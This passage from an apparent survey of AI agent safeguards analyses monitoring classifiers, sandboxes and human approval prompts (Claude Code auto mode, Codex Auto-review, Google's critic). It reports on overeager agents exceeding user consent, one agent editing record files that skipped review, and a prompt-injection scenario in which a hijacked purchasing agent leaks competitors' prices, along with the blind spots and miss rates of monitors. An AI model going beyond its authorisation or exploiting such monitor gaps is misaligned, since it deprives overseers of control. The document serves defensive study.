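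Google does not appear to have published error rates for the critic. Parker says that automated red teaming gives Google an attack success rate after each engineering change, but reports no figures. Google Cloud writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an attacker tries to hijack the agent with an injection, but this describes intended behavior, not measured results. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web with thousands of simulated sites that Google built to test Chrome's agent, so Google could probably estimate the rates.

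Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes two other checkers for its Gemini assistant: Policy Guardian, which inspects commands, scripts and file edits before they run, and the Action Safety Agent, which is meant to ask the user to confirm high-impact actions. Their error rates don't appear to be public either.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

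Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
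4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers the same input again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the classifier still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because an attacker's text would appear there. It also removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier.

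Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. The classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list of jobs or made it up.

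This matters less for the purchasing agent's leak. The classifier's input would show that the employee had asked for a comparison of quotes and that the agent was trying to submit a page of prices to a supplier's portal. One default rule forbids sending data to a service the user never specified, so the classifier should block the submission without needing to read the quote. The decision would be harder if the employee had asked the agent to tell that supplier when its contract ends, because the classifier would then have to determine whether permission to send a date also covers the prices.

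The user's messages strongly influence these decisions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's input contained the instruction to make it. This is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but a user may also paste in text from someone else's document, which the classifier would receive as part of the user's message.

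### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together in March 2026. They come from three separate datasets:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

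The second stage reviews only the actions the filter flagged, so it can't catch any that the filter missed. Based on these figures, it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the overeager ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier might treat this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history, even though the request doesn't mention it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

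The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful:

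- Harmful actions caught: 10 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 8
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

Only about one in six blocked actions would be harmful. The fast filter alone would block about nine harmful actions and about 850 harmless ones, so only about one in 90 of its blocks would be correct.

In this example, the second stage lets through about one more harmful action and avoids about 810 false alarms. It is worth using unless a missed harmful action does more harm than about 780 false alarms. With the miss rates for synthetic leaks instead, the break-even point is about 2,100 false alarms. Both break-even points depend on how common harmful actions are, and would be about ten times higher if only one action in 10,000 were harmful.

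A false alarm in auto mode usually does little harm, because the agent gets the reason for the block and tries another way. If every false alarm ended the session, a rate of 40 per 10,000 actions would be a serious problem for long tasks.

The calculation takes its false-positive rate from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees and its miss rate from 52 selected cases, so it is reliable only if harmful actions in ordinary work resemble those cases. The figure of 10 in 10,000 is also an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't report how often its agents attempt something harmful.

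Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### AmPermBench: a harder test of authorisation

Auto mode let through four of every five unsafe actions in its first independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 requests a systems engineer might make to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific their wording was, how many items they could cover, and whether they affected a test system or a live one.

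For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change. For example, if the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue, the rule allowed changes only to that user's jobs with that ticket number in that queue.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode on every request and examined the 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the authorised set. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

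| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The exemption for file edits explains 51 of the 115 misses. The test environments kept their records, including lists of jobs and stored objects, in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list directly, and auto mode allowed the edit without a review. The agent wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

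How much this exemption matters depends on what the project folder contains. A mistaken edit to ordinary source code does little damage until someone runs or publishes the code, and the developer can usually undo it. An edit to a configuration file that automatically controls a live system could take effect before anyone looks at it. The exemption was still in place in Claude Code 2.1.288, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents.

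The other 64 misses are more surprising, because the classifier did review those actions. Its 70.3% miss rate is about four times the 17% that Anthropic reported, but the two tests used very different tasks. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions in which an agent had gone too far. AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised items next to each other, often with names that differ by a single letter, and makes many requests vague.

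These tasks also depend on information that the classifier doesn't have. To know whether a job belongs to the user, it may need the list of jobs, which reaches the agent as a tool result. The classifier isn't shown tool results, because they could contain injected text. Ji, Li and colleagues suggest that it relies partly on the size of an operation instead. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request was broadest, although differences between the tasks explain some of this gap.

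The overall figure also depends on the mix of tasks. One task, deleting stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

AmPermBench tests whether auto mode's classifier can tell where a user's permission ends. That ability matters for catching a hijack that stays close to the user's task, such as one that adds prices to a message the employee asked for. The benchmark contains no attackers, so it doesn't measure how well auto mode stops goal hijacking.

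### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. To act outside these limits, Codex must request approval, and in Auto-review mode a separate agent answers the request instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

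Seven blocks in 10,000 actions is far fewer than the 40 or so false alarms calculated for auto mode. The sandbox leaves OpenAI's reviewer much less to review, so the difference shows that a well-chosen sandbox can reduce false alarms, but not that the reviewer is more accurate.

The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to gather more information, though it rarely does.

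| Checker | Actions that skip it | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | None described | Metadata about the proposed action |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Read-only actions, edits inside the project, actions the user's narrow rules allow | User messages and tool calls |
| Codex Auto-review | Everything the sandbox or existing rules allow | User messages, the agent's updates, tool calls and tool results |

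If the reviewer could see tool results, it could find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it. In the purchasing example, it might also notice that the request for old contracts came from the supplier. But it would also read the supplier's explanation, and might accept it as the agent did. If the sandbox allowed the agent to submit forms to the portal, the reviewer wouldn't be involved.

Trębacz and colleagues report results for several test sets from April 2026. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes injections that delete or alter data, though Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a separate set of difficult cases, the reviewer objected to at least one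 action in 96.1% of runs.

OpenAI measured how often the reviewer blocks acceptable requests by giving it requests that users had already approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if the users were right, because correctly denying a dangerous request that a user had approved by mistake would count as an error.

OpenAI's testers also found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these cases but don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

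### Attacks on the classifier

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attack auto mode for two weeks before it became the default in Claude Code. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether the code is about to go to a public or a private repository. These facts come from software rather than from text the agent has read, so they restore some of the missing context without exposing the classifier to tool results.

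Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more useful, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it had been given. Anthropic doesn't say how the changes affected false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

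Anthropic has also put sending code or secrets to an outside destination in a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. The classifier therefore no longer has to judge whether the user consented to such a transfer. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The change should prevent the mistakes about consent that caused many of the earlier misses, provided the classifier recognises the action as a leak.

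### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex on indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

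| Model | Attack success without the checker | Attack success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The absence of successful attacks with auto mode is weak evidence of how well its classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without the classifier. Their average attack success rate without auto mode was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models.

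With Auto-review, the number of runs in which an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded fell from 137 to 42, a reduction of about 69%. This is well below the 99.3% that OpenAI measured on its own injection cases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI used different attacks and tested only the reviewer's decisions, whereas some of the harmful actions in the Trajectory Labs runs may never have reached the reviewer.

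Several details make it hard to rank the products. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. It used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a lower one. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and no later results for that version appear to be public.

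The 720 runs for each model are also not independent, because the ten runs of each scenario use the same task, tools and attack. A model that detects an attack in the first run will probably detect it in the other nine, so repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one.

A standard formula for repeated measurements gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

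n = 720 / (1 + 9ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If runs are unrelated, ρ is 0 and n is 720. If all ten runs always have the same result, ρ is 1 and n is 72. With no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.4% in the first case and about 4.1% in the second. If ρ were 0.5, n would be about 131 and the limit about 2.3%. All three limits assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of possible attacks. Ji, Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in AmPermBench by calculating their margins of error from whole requests instead of single actions.

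The same issue affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 42 successful runs could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. The overall rate would be the same either way, but five attacks that nearly always work would be more useful to an attacker than 42 that each work one time in ten.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about injection. He notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers (covered in the next section). He is particularly doubtful about its protection against malicious software packages, because installing a package can look like a normal part of a programming task.

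## Approval checkpoints: what human review catches

In some cases, Progent, Meta's Rule of Two and Claude Code fall back on an approval checkpoint, where the agent waits for a person to agree. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees and how carefully they read it.

### What an informed approval contains

An approval is informed if the person knows four things before deciding: the action, its target, the data involved, and where the request came from. Suppose the purchasing agent has to ask the employee before it submits the form to the third supplier. The prompt could be short or informed:

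| | Short prompt | Informed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submit a form | Submit a form, which nobody can recall afterwards |
| Target | The third supplier's portal | The third supplier's portal |
| Data | Not shown | Prices, discounts and end dates from four contracts, two of them with this supplier's competitors |
| Origin | Not shown | A paragraph in the third quote; the employee asked only for a comparison |

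The short prompt is accurate, but an employee negotiating with this supplier has little reason to refuse it. The employee can recognize the leak only from the data and the origin.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. A reviewer can see the problem only if they know how the agent made the file and what the user originally asked for.

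The approval screen shows the user's original instruction word for word and the exact action. It also describes, in one sentence, the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. The screen also shows when evidence is missing.

It also matters who writes the approval prompt. A hijacked agent might describe the submission as a compatibility check because it has accepted that as its task. Hossain and colleagues take the facts from software that records each tool call and tracks which files came from which data, never from the agent's account. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also suggests showing people the labels on the data, because an attacker can't change them.

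An approval should also cover only what the person saw. If the agent edited the page after the employee agreed to it, the employee would have approved something they never read. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the software repeats its check when the details of the call change.

### Approving an action, a plan or a document

Approving an action means agreeing to one tool call. This is the most specific kind of approval, because the form's contents exist by the time the agent asks. But the employee would also get a prompt for every earlier action that needed approval. The employee would probably agree to a request to search the contract archive, because it looks harmless.

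Approving a plan means agreeing to a series of steps before the agent starts. The purchasing agent's first plan is harmless, so the employee should approve it. Plan approval helps only if the agent has to ask again when it adds the compatibility check. The employee could then stop the leak before the agent opened any contracts. But they might reasonably approve the new step because, as in plan scoring, it doesn't specify the data.

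*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that most current agents complete the whole task before the user inspects the result. The purchasing agent's recommendation would pass that inspection, but the prices would already be gone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 participants in the 2025 study preferred to confirm steps during the task.

Prudentia, the policy-aware version of FIDES, can ask the user to endorse an untrusted document or message, which means declaring it trustworthy, before its planner reads it. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the user doesn't have to approve each later action that requires a trusted context. In the paper's example, a harmless email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action, so endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals.

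An endorsement also covers the parts of a document that the person hasn't read. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the employee to endorse the third quote. The employee knows the supplier, has seen the price on the first page, and agrees. The compatibility paragraph becomes trusted along with the price, so Prudentia's policy allows the submission without an approval prompt, as if the company had mislabelled the quote. The employee has in effect approved the leak without seeing a prompt that mentions competitors' prices.

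Endorsement suits the to-do list because the user wants the agent to follow the email's instructions. The employee wants the agent only to use the facts in the quote, which is a narrower kind of trust. An interface could, for example, let the employee endorse just the price and warranty terms.

Requiring the permitted-flow rule as well would still block the leak, because an endorsement doesn't change who may read the contracts. Prudentia's designers chose not to offer a similar one-off request to relax confidentiality. They argue that whether someone may receive private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each such action.

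### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

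Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

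Anthropic sells auto mode and published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful too.

The published results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, and fatigue might not explain the whole decline.

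Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but the rate is hard to interpret because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently give plans more thought. But many may simply want a different approach, and the figure doesn't show that they would notice a step an attacker had added.

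The rules that users write to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

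Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using only real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. At the level of damage to a live system, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

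### What independent studies found

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and assigned each volunteer to one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
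| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but only 20 people used each screen. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

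Even with the best approval screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The software behind that screen did better when it blocked actions on its own. In a separate test with a small Llama model, it reduced the share of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. That test assumed the software had a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

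In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though there was no attacker.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model handled routine actions first, which reduced the prompts from 18 to 10. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them. In this short session, fewer prompts didn't make people better at spotting overreach.

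A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the overreach. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the others, but warns that "ask" postpones the decision without making refusal more likely, so it is not a neutral compromise. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

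People's decisions varied with the action. Of the participants who decided on everything, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the user's trip publicly. People apparently find it easy to approve an unrequested action that seems helpful, as the supplier's compatibility check would.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice when an agent is working against them. In the study, 303 people completed ordinary tasks with agents the researchers had compromised, including one that leaked private information by email and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, 8.6% of those who had seen a single notice at the start reported anything unusual, compared with 20.0% of those who had a constant reminder and 25.0% of those who had an alert that interrupted their work. Technical specialists did no better than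 other users.

The paper describes the three groups as about equal in size, but its results list 183, 60 and 60 people, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. The study also measured what people noticed rather than what they approved. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and Yan's participants caught far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, probably partly because they saw them more often. Bad requests made up half of all requests for the volunteers and seven in 18 for Yan's participants, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. The tasks differed in many other ways, but Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary work in this respect because real hijacks are rare.

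### Counting the interruptions

People may review less carefully when prompts are frequent, so it helps to know how many prompts an agent needs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces two measures. Let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person during task i.

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **Completion at k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k, meaning with at most k interventions in that task.

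Suppose an agent completes five tasks, which need 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 approvals. Its load is the total, 7. It completes two of the five tasks without any approvals, so completion at k = 0 is 40%. With one approval allowed per task, it completes three, so completion at k = 1 is 60%. If the agent also failed a sixth task, its load would still be 7, but the completion rates would fall to 33% and 50%.

The paper applies the measures to AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The results below are for GPT-5, averaged over five runs without attacks:

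| Agent | Load | Completion at k = 0 | Completion at k = 1 | Completion with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, which asks only when a check fails | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The ordinary agent without labels needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every 11. Besides asking for endorsements, Prudentia must justify reading untrusted text before it does so, which helps it avoid making its context untrusted unnecessarily.

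The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had a load of 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, though it also completed more tasks (61.4% against 56.3%). Because the load counts only completed tasks, failing more often can lower an agent's load, so comparing agents requires both measures.

On WASP, the browser test, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were to upvote a post or comment on one, which the agent could do without reading anything other users had written.

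These results assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, but the user studies suggest that they will often get these decisions wrong. The load also counts an endorsement as a single interruption, although reading a whole quote carefully takes much longer than checking one payment. Prudentia interrupts people less often, but nobody has shown that they review the remaining requests more carefully.

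### Which actions should still stop for a person

The main argument for frequent prompts is that only the user knows what they meant. A classifier can't always tell whether "clean up old branches" includes the remote ones, but the person who wrote the request can. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they decided on every action, and they blocked more than half of the overreach. Prompts also let people see what an agent is doing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review.

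The argument against relying on human review is that people can't keep up this level of attention. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 decisions a day would take about 27 minutes with short prompts and 55 minutes with consequence summaries. Few people will spend an hour a day on this, and the rest can approve without reading or write a rule that turns the prompts off.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It notes that people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them, and finds that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can neither inspect nor control.

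The evidence favours asking for approval rarely, before actions whose harm would be serious and hard to undo, and giving the person enough information to decide. Chrome's agent takes roughly this approach. According to Parker, it asks before opening banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, but it can only do so when it recognises that it is about to take such an action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

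Reversible actions can often go ahead without an approval prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. This would suit deleting a backed-up file, but not sending a message that might leak data.

The purchasing agent could therefore read quotes and send routine delivery questions without asking, but stop for approval before sending out anything that came from a contract. Software that tracks where data came from can make this distinction. If it can't determine where a page came from, Hossain and colleagues suggest referring the decision to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

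Companies also have to decide what an agent should learn from earlier answers. Yan proposes that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule allowing them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If the employee had approved five delivery questions to the third supplier, a rule based only on the recipient would also let the page of prices through. A safer rule would allow only messages to that supplier that contain nothing from the contracts.

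Refusals can be ambiguous in the same way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If the employee refuses the form and the agent takes this as an objection to the portal, it may try to email the same page. The prompt could instead let the employee forbid sharing contract terms with this supplier by any route, and a monitor could then enforce that rule for the rest of the task.

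## Combining the controls

In the original purchasing example, withholding the contract archive is enough to stop the leak. The other three controls matter more when a task needs both private documents and outside contact. For example, the employee might ask the agent to compare the three quotes with the company's current contracts and to tell the third supplier when its own contract ends.

### One task through four controls

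The third quote still contains the compatibility paragraph, and the agent still accepts it, so the agent prepares two submissions to the supplier's portal. One gives the end date of that supplier's contract. The other is the page of prices, discounts and end dates from four contracts, two of them with competitors.

| Control | Information it uses | Decision | What reaches the next control |
|---|---|---|---|
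| Permissions | The access the operator granted for this task | The agent may read quotes and contracts and submit forms to this supplier, but may not reach other addresses | Both submissions |
| Policy | Which files each submission came from, and who may read them | Allow the date, because the supplier signed that contract; block the price page, because it draws on competitors' contracts | The date |
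| Score | The employee's request and the full text of the form | Allow the date, because the employee asked the agent to send it | The date |
| Approval | The action, target, data and origin | The employee agrees | The date goes to the supplier |

The monitor can distinguish the two submissions only if the software takes the date from the third supplier's contract alone and keeps the other suppliers' documents out of the planner's input. Otherwise, label creep causes the monitor to block both submissions.

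Now suppose someone has mislabeled the competitors' contracts so that any approved supplier can read them. The monitor then allows the price page. A good scorer should still block it, because the employee asked to send one date and the form contains a page of prices. If the scorer fails, the employee gets an approval prompt. But the software that fills in the prompt uses the same records as the monitor, so it might describe all four contracts as suitable for suppliers. One wrong label would then defeat the policy and mislead the employee who was supposed to catch the policy's mistakes.

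### Do layers multiply protection?

If three controls each miss 10% of leaks, multiplying the rates suggests that only one leak in 1,000 gets past all three. For two controls, A and B, the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Multiplying the separate rates works only if B is no more likely to miss a leak that A has missed than any other leak.

Claude Code's auto mode has two layers, a probe that scans incoming text and a classifier that checks actions. Anthropic writes that they "compound", meaning that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. This is a weaker claim than saying that their miss rates multiply.

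The study with 1,053 paid testers makes it possible to test multiplication for a different pair, the classifier and a person. These are the counts from Anthropic, completed by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, 9.5% of the commands (0.110 × 0.864), or about 100, would have got past both. The number that got past both was 110, or 10.4%. Adding the testers therefore reduced the misses by 0.6 percentage points, rather than the 1.5 expected under independence.

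The likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If each pair of decisions were independent of the others, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But the published results don't give the number of different commands, and the gap would be less certain if a few commands were repeated many times.

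A reviewer this inattentive adds very little to the classifier. For every 176 dangerous commands, the testers caught one that the classifier had missed. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one additional leak or deletion.

A careful reviewer could help much more. With the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If a reviewer like that made mistakes independently of the classifier, 2.7% of dangerous commands would get past both. If the reviewer's catch rate fell as steeply on the classifier's misses as the testers' did, about 7.8% would get past both. Both estimates combine results from very different tasks, so they give only a rough range.

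The study also couldn't measure the main advantage a real user has, which is knowing what they agreed to, because the paid testers had little such knowledge. This knowledge matters because most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests were mistakes about consent.

Controls are more likely to make different mistakes if they rely on different information. A label check doesn't depend on the wording of a quote, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it, but it can fail if the label is wrong. A classifier that reads the outgoing form might detect the prices even then. An attacker who can test attacks in advance will still look for one that gets past both controls, and multiplying their miss rates on fixed attacks doesn't account for that.

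### Acceptable decisions that add up to a leak

Data can leak even when every control works. Suppose the agent saves its page of prices in a project folder that only buyers can open, so the monitor allows it. Every evening, a second agent sends any new files in that folder to suppliers. An administrator approved this months ago, when the folder held only product questions. Both actions were acceptable on their own, but together they give the prices to the supplier. To prevent this, the label has to stay with the file so that the second agent's monitor can check it.

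The same problem can arise within one agent, for instance if it writes a harmful script in one step and runs it in the next. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the contents of the script when the agent runs it, and to treat a chain of commands as one action.

Controls can also fail when nobody revisits earlier decisions as circumstances change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario close to the purchasing example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate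 because a trusted agent took every action.

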